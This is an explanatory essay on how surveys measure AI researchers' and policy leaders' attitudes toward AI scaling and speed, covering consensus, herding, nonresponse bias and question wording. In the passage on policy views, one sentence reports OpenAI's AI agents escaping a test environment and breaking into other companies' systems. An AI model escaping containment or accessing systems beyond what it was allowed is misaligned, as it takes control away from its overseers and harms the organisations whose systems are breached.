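# Measuring whether AI researchers and policy leaders share a prevailing attitude toward scaling and speed

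## What is being measured: attitudes, forecasts, consensus and groupthink

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their systems in recent years mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power while largely keeping existing methods. Many commentators say that AI researchers and the policy leaders who fund and regulate the research share a favourable attitude toward scaling and want progress to go as fast as possible.

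The claim comes in several versions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025, complained in January 2026 of a "herd effect" that has everyone in Silicon Valley working on the same thing, in an interview that appears in DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching*. The columnist Parmy Olson had already made the charge against Meta when LeCun's departure became known, in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (2025). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that there seemed to be "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

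All three are statements about what other people think, and listening to whoever speaks most often is a poor way to check them. Checking them properly requires deciding exactly what to ask and then asking the people concerned.

It matters who is right, partly because legislators already rely on the supposed agreement. Roll Call reported that Republicans in Congress cite the race with China as a reason for lighter regulation, quicker permits and more coal power. Meeks cited it as a reason to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that thinking in terms of a race rewards speed over caution and pushes aside the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive. If the experts are divided, no one can cite their agreement as a reason to skip that analysis.

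Researchers, too, are worse off when they misjudge what others in their field believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe some of the effects in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. A young researcher may drop a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers to dislike it. Authors may devote pages to defending a position most of their readers already hold, or build an argument on a premise much of the field rejects.

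### Four things one person can hold

A forecast is a belief about what will happen, for instance that AI progress will be fast. A technical belief is about the means, here mainly whether scaling will be enough to reach some level of ability. An evaluation is a judgement about what would be good. The most relevant evaluation here is a person's speed preference, their view on whether AI progress should be slower, unchanged or faster. A policy view is a belief about what someone should do, for instance that governments should license large models or that laboratories should agree on a common pace.

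Ines, an invented researcher, trains language models at a leading AI laboratory. She expects AI to do most of her own job within three years. She doubts that larger models alone will achieve this and expects it to take a new training method. She wishes AI would take twenty years to reach that point, because she doesn't think anyone is ready for it. She opposes a pause by her own employer, because a less careful rival would then take the lead, but she would gladly support a treaty that also bound its rivals.

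A survey limited to forecasts would probably class Ines as an enthusiast, while a survey about scaling would class her as a sceptic. An observer who inferred attitudes from jobs would conclude that she favours speed. Asked about "a pause", she would say no or yes depending on who would be pausing. None of these methods would record her speed preference, which is what the claim is about.

Some people do hold views like Ines's. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that automate AI research, yet 20 of the 25 named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were not chosen at random, and 182 people had been invited, so the interviews show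 that some researchers hold both views but provide little evidence of how common this is. A larger group of laboratory employees expressed a similar view in July 2026, when they signed a request for the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone could sign that request and still want AI development to continue at full speed today.

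The larger surveys that asked about both forecasts and evaluations also show a gap between them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the date from a similar survey the year before. Respondents were divided on speed. When asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 34.7% chose a slower rate, 26.9% the current one and 38.4% a faster one. Many more respondents were optimistic about the outcome than favored faster progress, with 68.3% saying that good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones.

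Still, forecasts and preferences about speed are related. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024, and 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. (The term usually means a system with abilities as broad as a person's, but the questionnaire left it undefined.) Those who agreed were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey doesn't show which belief influences the other. People who want AI quickly may persuade themselves that AGI is inevitable, or people who think it can't be stopped may decide to get on with it. A forecast is therefore some evidence of how fast someone wants AI developed, but a poor measure of it, particularly in groups where those who expect fast progress are often alarmed by it. Williams (2026), in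 *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observed in November 2026 that many people in AI and in AI safety had come to expect that AI will soon automate its own development. Many people in AI safety took up the subject because that prospect frightens them.

A person may credit scaling with past progress and doubt that it has much further to run. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the twelve experts convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI for its 2026 report attributed the main advances of the past five years to scaling, but judged that the approach was running short of new high-quality data and had become too expensive. This is evidence of what twelve people believed in November 2026, not of what scaling can do. Technical beliefs also don't determine a person's wider outlook. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places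 LeCun, who expects slow progress, in the same camp as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expect dramatic progress within a few years. Members of this camp all expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the world's political and economic order.

People's evaluations of fast AI development don't always match the policies they support. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023) examines the motives of some signatories. All of them objected to the unchecked speed of development, but many thought a six-month pause was neither realistic nor the best remedy. They signed because they shared the letter's evaluation and wanted to draw attention to it. Conversely, someone who generally favors speed can accept a slowdown for a particular reason. Axios'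 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but in July 2026, after OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

### Four states of a group

A prevailing attitude is an evaluation that a clear majority of a defined group holds, or one that the group treats as its default. A group's default can differ from what most of its members think, so conference talks, budgets and speeches that all favor greater scale and speed are consistent with at least four situations. Members may agree, each for their own reasons. They may agree because they have followed one another. A vocal minority may be mistaken for the majority. Or the group may follow a default that few members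 privately support.

Four terms help to keep these apart.

Consensus is a high degree of agreement within a defined group on a stated proposition, as judged by a threshold or index the investigator chose in advance. The term describes how much people agree, regardless of how they came to agree.

Herding means moving one's stated judgement closer to other people's than one's own evidence supports. It can produce a consensus that looks as solid to outsiders as any other.

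Groupthink is a failure of group decision-making in which pressure to agree suppresses doubts and alternatives. The term applies to groups that deliberate and make decisions together, such as a company's leadership or a committee, so it fits a laboratory better than it fits a field of many thousands of people who never meet as a group.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. A view can then shape what people say in public even if few of them hold it.

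The first step is to survey the group's members anonymously. If a clear majority favours speed in private as well as in public, the group has a consensus, though how it formed remains an open question. If not, the impression of agreement comes from something else, and the next step is to ask members to guess how their colleagues answered. If their guesses are about right, a loud minority has misled only outsiders. But members who greatly overestimate their colleagues' support for speed have also been misled, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance.

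| State of the group | Anonymous answers | Members' guesses about colleagues | Judgements made before hearing colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on independent grounds | Clear majority | About right | Same majority |
| Agreement through herding | Clear majority | About right | More scattered |
| Loud minority taken for the majority | No majority | About right among members, too high among outsiders | No majority |
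| Default that few privately hold | No majority | Far too high | No majority |

The table has no row for groupthink because a questionnaire is unlikely to detect it. Stronger evidence would come from minutes, drafts or later testimony showing that the members of a group making a decision had doubts, withheld them under pressure and never examined the alternatives.

Real groups do not always fit the table neatly. The NLP survey, conducted in May and June 2022, found the clearest known mismatch on scaling between researchers' views and their predictions of their peers' views. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would practically solve any important problem in their field, but on average they predicted that 47% would agree. Michael and colleagues suspect that the popular discussion of large models did not reflect the community's views. If so, a loud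 minority had misled the community's own members. But respondents still predicted a roughly even split, so they overestimated one side's support without seeing it as the dominant view. The proposition also made a strong claim, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

A few public statements are also a poor guide to what policy leaders think. In September 2026, months after Meeks's remark about an overwhelming consensus, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate on slowing their race until safety work caught up, in a statement on the site of the New York State Assembly (2026). Someone who heard only these lawmakers would get the opposite impression of what policy leaders want from the one Meeks's remark gives.

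Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently than when they herd, copying one another. Suppose that eleven researchers each have a 70% chance of being right about whether scaling will suffice. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, although the unanimous vote will look more impressive. This calculation applies to forecasts and technical beliefs, which can turn out to be right or wrong. It applies to preferences about speed only to the extent that they rest on such beliefs.

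LeCun's complaint does not by itself establish herding. Companies will also converge on one method if each has looked at the same results and found them good, and in the same article Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of AI models, says that language models keep improving. Hiring can also produce agreement. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that deep believers tend to leave universities for the leading laboratories, which can make a laboratory unanimous without anyone changing their mind. Pressure to conform can also discourage the bold view. One interviewee said that an academic who raises the prospect of runaway AI progress risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

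### How a survey turns answers into an estimate

The population is the whole group that a claim is about. Investigators rarely reach all of it, so they invite people from a list called the sampling frame. Those who answer make up the sample, and investigators use their answers to estimate how everyone else would answer.

The margin of error is how far chance alone is likely to move that estimate from the true share. For a share $p$ among $n$ people drawn at random, the usual 95% margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which means that 95 of 100 such samples would give an estimate within that distance of the true share. Halving the margin requires four times as many people. In the NLP survey, $p$ was 0.17 and $n$ was at most 327, which gives a margin of roughly four percentage points. The predicted 47% is far outside that margin.

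The formula assumes a random sample, but samples in surveys of AI researchers are not quite random because people choose whether to answer. If those who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, the result is nonresponse bias, which can be much larger than the margin of error. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and 38.4% of those who answered the question on pace wanted faster progress. The share among everyone contacted would be 31% if 30% of the nonrespondents wanted faster progress, and 48% if 50% of them did. Ruling out either case would require outside information about the nonrespondents.

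A small margin of error also does not show that respondents agree. The 2023 survey had a narrower interval around its combined forecast than the previous survey, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because more people answered, not because individual predictions had converged. Similarly, ten times as many respondents would have made the estimates of the three shares for speed preferences more precise without making the field any less divided.

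## Who counts as an AI researcher, and who answers the survey

AI researchers have no official register like the medical registers a pollster can use to survey doctors. Investigators must therefore decide who counts, find a record that names such people, collect their email addresses and hope for replies. They lose people at every step, and those who answer may think differently from the rest.

Three large surveys took different approaches. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the survey that Grace and colleagues describe, and a team at University College London ran the one by O'Donovan and colleagues. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the polling organisation Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 people whom it calls AI experts.

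### Drawing up the list

Grace and colleagues counted as a researcher anyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That produced about 21,800 names, and they found email addresses for 20,066. Their 2022 survey had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers from the four added venues held opinions similar to those from the original two, so the choice among leading technical venues seems to matter little.

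The London team surveyed a broader group. It collected 43,325 articles that researchers had posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where papers often appear before peer review, in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. The articles had 165,226 authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them at random. This pool includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and most of the others said "somewhat".

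Pew's staff chose 21 conferences from 2023 and 2024 and listed the authors and speakers who lived in the United States. The conferences included NeurIPS and AAAI, as well as trade shows and meetings on fairness, finance and government. An executive who spoke at a trade show could therefore count as an expert, but even leading researchers were excluded if they lived outside the United States.

| Survey | Whom the list covers | When people answered | Addresses emailed | Responses analysed | Share of addresses | Payment |
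|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 13.8% | $50 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors on arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% | None |
| Pew Research Center | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences, US residents only | August–October 2024 | 7,933 | 1,013 | 12.8% | $25 |

With frames this different, two surveys can disagree even if nobody has changed their mind.

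### Who is missing

The most serious gap is staff at the leading AI companies who no longer publish. They do much of the work that claims about scaling describe, yet all three sampling frames depend on papers or conference talks. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies use it, but 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They warn that secrecy may make AI researchers harder to hear from as companies come to dominate the field. In Pew's sample, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company, and 40% were students. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) had 2,385 respondents, of whom 82.8% were academics.

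The missing staff may be too few to change a result about the field as a whole, where each researcher counts once. But a sample made up mostly of academics is nearly useless for claims about the people who decide how large the next model will be.

Researchers at universities and companies seem to think differently about AI. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than the laboratory researchers were. In Pew's survey, 63% of respondents at companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, against 55% of those at universities. That gap is modest, and doubling the share of company staff in the sample would raise the overall figure by less than two percentage points. But most companies are not frontier laboratories, where opinion may differ more from that of academics.

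Researchers can survey laboratory staff if the employer cooperates. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic employees for *The AI expectations gap* and found that 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. These forecasts come from one company's staff. They show how unusual expectations inside a laboratory can be, but not how fast its staff want AI to advance.

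Language also narrows the samples, because the London team and Pew both offered their questionnaires only in English. The London respondents worked in 92 countries, but 25% were in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and only 8% in China. Anyone who has published in English can presumably read the questionnaire, but may be less inclined to spend time on it. Researchers who publish only in Chinese are unlikely to be on the list. Their absence is a problem because so much of the case for speed rests on assumptions about what people in China want.

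Grace and colleagues found some evidence that region affects both who responds and what they forecast. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task eleven years sooner than other respondents did. A sample with too few Asian researchers will therefore give later forecasts than the full list of invitees would. It is unclear whether this imbalance also distorts the answers on preferred speed.

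The six venues AI Impacts used also leave out the main conferences on AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Pew's list includes two of those conferences.

### From invitation to answer

To keep the topic from influencing who took part, AI Impacts told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". The team tested whether money would help by offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone and sent several reminders. Of the 20,066 email addresses, 18,459 worked. At those addresses, 3,270 people opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question, which gives the 15% response rate.

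Far fewer people answered most of the individual questions than took the survey, because each respondent received a random selection. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that only 675 people answered the question about the preferred rate of progress. Random assignment adds no bias, but the smaller sample widens the margin of error to about 3.6 percentage points for the 34.7% who wanted slower progress.

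Pew's trial launch in August 2024 brought in very few completed questionnaires, so its staff waited for the academic year to begin, tested a $25 gift card on 400 people and rewrote the invitation to stress the topic. Pew reports a final response rate of 12%, counting people for whom it never found an address. Stressing the topic probably brings in more people, but the additional respondents are likely to be people who already care about it.

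The London team did not pay respondents and sent two reminders. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire, and the team reports this share, 7.6%, as its response rate. Only 5,318 people (5.3%) finished. The team then kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked the consent box, which left 4,260, or about 4.3% of those invited. Including partial responses in a response rate is a recognised convention, but every percentage in the London results describes these 4,260 people.

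Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, contrasts the London survey's 4% response rate with her own 15% in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because her 15% includes people who answered only one question and excludes email addresses that failed. Counting only finished questionnaires and dividing by all addresses emailed narrows the gap to 13.2% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for the London team. Grace also objects that the London team apparently took no steps to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. O’Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that "we can assume some self-selection bias" but do not estimate its size.

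### People who decline, and what the tests can detect

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

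This objection is partly about wording and partly about who responds. If researchers who find talk of catastrophe overblown skip the survey because of how the questions look, the remaining respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole, and may also be more likely to favor slowing down.

Others ignored the invitation for more ordinary reasons. Mitchell, for example, generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that this would leave the survey with younger respondents, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. AI Impacts replies that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. That is true when seniority is measured by citations, but less so when it is measured by experience. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave such an outcome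 at least a 5% chance, compared with 48.0% of those with twenty or more years in their field.

The figure for citations comes from the most useful check any of the three teams made. Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, and looked up their sex, region, citations, career stage and type of employer from public sources. The largest difference was in type of employer, with people in industry 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up about a tenth of either group.

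Such a comparison can show that a group of people is missing from the survey, but not whether people in the same group who didn't answer hold different opinions from those who did. Dietterich's refusal suggests that some do.

Grace also argues in the FAQ that if the subject had repelled many people, more of them should have left once they saw it. Of those who answered one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. This is a fair point about people who came to the survey without knowing its subject. But Dietterich compared the questions with those of "previous years", so he already knew the series, and a vague invitation could not have hidden the subject from him.

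Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but she argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. That figure also limits how much this group could have distorted the answers on speed. In the extreme case, where all of them wanted slower progress and none belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the share who wanted slower progress from 34.7% to about 27%.

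There is very little evidence about refusals like Dietterich's. In the 2024 survey, Grace gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Tens of thousands of people received the invitation, and twelve used the link. Two of the twelve wanted to prevent something they expected such research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI. Grace thinks about 10% of nonrespondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts it is that many. If 10% did, and none of them want slower progress, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the share who want slower progress would be about 32% instead of 34.7%. Grace is right that this effect is small, provided that the other 90% of nonrespondents do resemble the respondents.

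### What follows without assumptions, and with them

Nobody has tested that last condition, so it is worth asking what the data show without it. Let $r$ be the share of invited people who answered, $p$ the share of them who want slower progress, and $q$ the unknown share among those who did not answer. The share among everyone invited is

$$s = rp + (1-r)q.$$

In the AI Impacts survey, the response rate $r$ was about 0.15, and the share $p$ of respondents who wanted slower progress was about 0.35. If none of the nonrespondents want slower progress, the share $s$ of everyone invited who want it is $0.15 \times 0.35$, or about 5%. If all of them do, $s$ is $0.15 \times 0.35 + 0.85$, or about 90%. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the true share is between about 5% and 90%.

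The width of this range is $1-r$, here 85 percentage points, and the number of respondents does not affect it. The London survey analysed over 1,400 more responses than AI Impacts did, but its range is about 96 points wide because its analysis includes a smaller share of the people invited.

The ends of the range are implausible. The upper one requires that all of the roughly 15,700 people who received the invitation and didn't answer want AI to slow down. It is more sensible to ask how different the nonrespondents would have to be to overturn a particular conclusion. For a majority of those invited to have wanted faster progress in October 2023, about 52% of the nonrespondents must have wanted it, compared with 38.4% of the respondents, a gap of nearly 14 points. For a majority to have wanted slower progress, the gap would have to be 18 points. Gaps of that size are possible, but anyone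 who claims that most of those invited favoured faster progress would need to explain why the nonrespondents differed so much from the respondents.

Weighting is the usual way to reduce the range to a single figure. The investigator counts answers from underrepresented groups more heavily, so that each group's share of the sample matches its share of the list. If 20% of nonrespondents worked in industry, then by Grace and colleagues' ratio, about 12% of respondents would too, as would about 19% of everyone invited. If people in industry were also 20 points less likely than everyone else to want slower progress, weighting would lower the overall share who want it by only about 1.3 points.

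The precision comes from assuming that, within each group, the people who answered think like those who didn't. Weighting would let another senior academic who took part stand in for Dietterich, which his objection rules out. Weighting also requires knowing the make-up of the whole population. Pew Research Center did not weight its expert survey because no authoritative source describes the population of AI experts. In Pew's *Q&A*, the researcher Brian Kennedy answered "No" when asked whether the results represent the views of all AI experts.

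Another method compares early and late replies. People who answer only after several reminders almost didn't respond, so their opinions may be similar to those of nonrespondents. All three teams sent reminders and could make this comparison. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the response rate rose from 8–9% before the reminders to about 17% after them, so the early and late groups were nearly equal in size.

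In a hypothetical survey, 37% of the earlier half of respondents want slower progress, compared with 33% of the later half. If nonrespondents think like late responders, the share among everyone invited is about 33%. If support instead keeps falling at the same rate as people become more reluctant to respond, only about 11% of nonrespondents want slower progress, and the overall share is about 15%. The survey data are consistent with both estimates.

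Both versions treat nonresponse as reluctance that enough reminders would overcome. This fits Mitchell better than Dietterich, since more emails are unlikely to persuade someone who objects to the questions. News can also break while a survey is open, so late answers may differ from early ones simply because people have learned something. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the newsletter forecastingresearch, describes a round of forecasts that opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, near the end of the round, the evaluation organisation METR added a strong new model to a benchmark that forecasters were being asked about.

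Paying some people to respond is a cleaner test of whether respondents think differently from nonrespondents. AI Impacts chose at random whom to pay in its pilot, so the paid and unpaid groups should have started with the same opinions on average. If the paid group responds at a much higher rate but gives the same answers, the people who responded because of the money think like those who would have responded anyway. Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50. This still wouldn't show what people who would refuse any amount think, but it would probably reveal more about nonresponse bias than another thousand responses would.

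### How old the answers are

Even a perfect sample describes opinion only on the day people answered. AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey on 24 October and released the first results in early January 2024, but the journal version appeared in October 2025. Pew took five months to publish its results, from the end of October 2024 to April 2025. The London team closed its survey in July 2024, published a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), eight months later, and published its paper in March 2026.

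AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that its results were "coming soon", but in early January 2026 the AI Impacts blog still had no post about them. The London paper reported opinions that were nearly two years old when it appeared. These delays matter because researchers' forecasts can shift by more than a decade between surveys, as they did from 2022 to 2023.

More recent evidence is limited. Field and colleagues conducted interviews in 2025, but with only 25 people. The forecasting panel of April and May 2026 answered questions about what AI will be able to do, not how fast it should develop, and the Anthropic survey also covers expectations.

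*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is the nearest thing to an update on the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 34.7% of respondents preferred a slower rate of progress. Opinion may well have shifted that far in three years, as AI advanced very quickly. But "slowing or stopping frontier development" differs from a slower global rate of progress, and differences in who was invited or who declined could also produce a gap of this size. Measuring the shift would require putting the 2023 question to a fresh sample from the same six venues.

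## How the wording of questions about speed and scaling changes the answers

Two surveys of the same people in the same week can get different answers if their questions are worded differently. Survey researchers call this a framing effect when the change in wording or format shifts the answers without changing what is asked. But questions that look alike in a headline are often about different things, so there is no reason to expect the same answers.

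### Three questions about speed and scaling

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make people "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and added, "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked how much people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

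The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). One survey question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

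| Survey | When people answered | What they judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | The rate of global progress that would make them most optimistic | Much slower 5%, somewhat slower 30%, current speed 27%, somewhat faster 23%, much faster 16% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | About 40% disagreed, 29% agreed, the rest did neither |
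| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |

Telling respondents that any change affects all projects equally makes a large difference to their answers. Ines, the invented researcher, opposes a pause by her own employer because a less careful rival would take the lead. Grace and colleagues told respondents to set that worry aside, so she could choose "much slower". If they had asked about her employer alone, she would probably have kept the current speed. The 35% who preferred slower progress were thinking of a slowdown that everyone shares, so we can't tell from their answers how many would want one company or country to slow down alone.

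The answers also don't show how many researchers want a pause, because a pause was not among the options. Someone can wish that progress were slower but oppose every law that might slow it, for instance because she distrusts the regulators. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* nevertheless presented the result as bearing on "whether the development of AI needs a pause".

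"Current speed" is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about progress in their own area of AI, and 60% said it had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. To someone who expects progress to keep accelerating, "current speed" could mean the pace of October 2023 or the accelerating path that AI was already on. Holding progress to the October 2023 pace would be slower than that path. The meaning also changes with the date of the survey, so a respondent who chose "current speed" in 2023 and again today might be endorsing two very different rates.

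Of the 675 people who answered, 29 chose "other", and Grace and colleagues excluded them from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 646. Including them would lower the share who wanted faster progress only slightly, from 38.4% to 36.7%, though some of the 29 may have thought that the direction of progress matters more than its rate.

### What it means to disagree with "as quickly as possible"

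The London team's statement describes the fastest end of a scale. Someone who wants AI banned can disagree with it, and so can someone who wants somewhat faster progress but thinks "as quickly as possible" leaves no time for testing. The four in ten who disagreed therefore rejected maximum speed, but their answers don't show how many wanted AI to slow down.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offered a choice that the London statement lacks. The survey asked 111 AI professionals when they would prefer AGI to be built, and one option was "eventually, but not soon". AI safety researchers mostly favoured that option, while people in industry were more divided. The London scale would probably group anyone who chose it with people who never want AGI built.

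More respondents agreed with the London statement (29%) than chose "much faster" in the AI Impacts survey (16%), even though "as quickly as possible" sounds at least as extreme. This may be partly because the two teams invited different people, eight months apart. Some respondents may also have read "possible" as "responsibly possible". And the London team did not tell people to assume that everyone would move together, so a respondent who feared losing a race had a reason to agree.

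The format may have contributed too. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, a habit known as acquiescence. Suppose that a share $a$ of respondents would agree with any statement about the pace of AI, and that a share $t$ of the others really agree with this one. The share who tick "agree" is then

$$A = a + (1-a)t.$$

If $a$ were 10%, the observed 29% would mean that only about 21% of the others favoured maximum speed. If the statement had been reversed and opinions had stayed the same, about 50% would have agreed that AI should *not* be developed as quickly as possible, compared with the 40% who disagreed with the original. The 10% is only an illustration, and researchers may be less prone to acquiescence than most people. But acquiescence can only have inflated support for speed here, so correcting for it would make a majority for maximum speed even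 less likely.

A habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain part of the link between wanting AI quickly and believing that AGI is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues in London measured both with agree-disagree statements, and people who agree with everything will agree with both. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Some of the difference between those who accepted inevitability and those who rejected it is surely real, because it also appears in answers that people wrote in their own words. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who rejected inevitability and 2% of those who accepted it, a gap that a habit of agreeing could not produce. But this doesn't show how strong the link with speed would be with different wording.

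### Doubting that scaling will produce AGI

AAAI asked whether respondents expect scaling to lead to AGI, not whether they want more scaling. Someone who doubts that it will can still want larger models because they are useful or because they sell, while someone who is sure that it will may want scaling stopped for that reason. The 76% that O'Donovan and colleagues quote from the AAAI report therefore does not measure opposition to scaling.

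The surveys also asked about strong claims. In the 2022 NLP survey, respondents rejected the claim that scaling would solve practically any important problem in their field, and AAAI's respondents rejected the claim that it would produce AGI. Neither team asked whether scaling would keep producing large gains, which is closer to what a company has to decide before it pays for a bigger model. Answers also depend on what respondents think "AGI" means. Someone who takes it to mean a system that can do everything a person can, including physical work, can easily answer "unlikely", but someone who thinks of a very capable office assistant might answer differently. The London team warned that its results on AGI depend on how people understood the term.

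A second AAAI item comes closer to an evaluation. When respondents had to choose a priority, 77% chose designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI. But few people would vote against acceptable risks, and someone who wants AGI pursued both quickly and safely has to choose between the two. The answers show that pursuing AGI regardless of risk has little support, but they don't measure what pace people would accept once the risks were acceptable.

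These opinions date from early 2025 or earlier, and AI has changed a great deal since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a comparison of decisions that AI and human researchers made during AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models in-house had grown a hundredfold in six months.

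Whether progress of this kind counts against the 76% depends on what "current" means. Tech Brew pointed out in April 2025 that the London survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Some of AAAI's respondents may have counted such models as a current approach and others as a new one, so two people who both answered "unlikely" could disagree today about whether the same model supports their answer. If AAAI repeated the question now, "current approaches" would include everything laboratories have added since, so a lower figure would not necessarily mean anyone had changed their mind about scaling.

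### Why the number of answers varies

Grace and colleagues assigned questions at random, so they had 646 usable answers on speed, 1,714 on when machines will be able to do every task, and 774 on when machines will be able to do every job.

Random assignment makes it harder to connect one answer with another. If the draws for two questions are independent, the expected number of people who saw both is the product of the two group sizes divided by the total. For the questions about speed and the automation of every job, that is about $675 \times 774 / 2778$, or 188 people. Splitting them by whether they expect automation early or late, and then by preferred speed, leaves groups of a few dozen. The AI Impacts survey is therefore better at showing how many researchers hold each opinion than at showing who holds several at once, as Ines does.

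The London team invited all 4,260 respondents to write down what worried them most about AI, and 3,718 wrote something. The other 542 may have had no worries or no time. The people who answered selected themselves, unlike those in the random groups.

### What happens when only the wording changes

Grace and colleagues tested several wordings by giving them to random groups. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The forecast reached a 50% chance after 34 years in the first group and after 17 years in the second.

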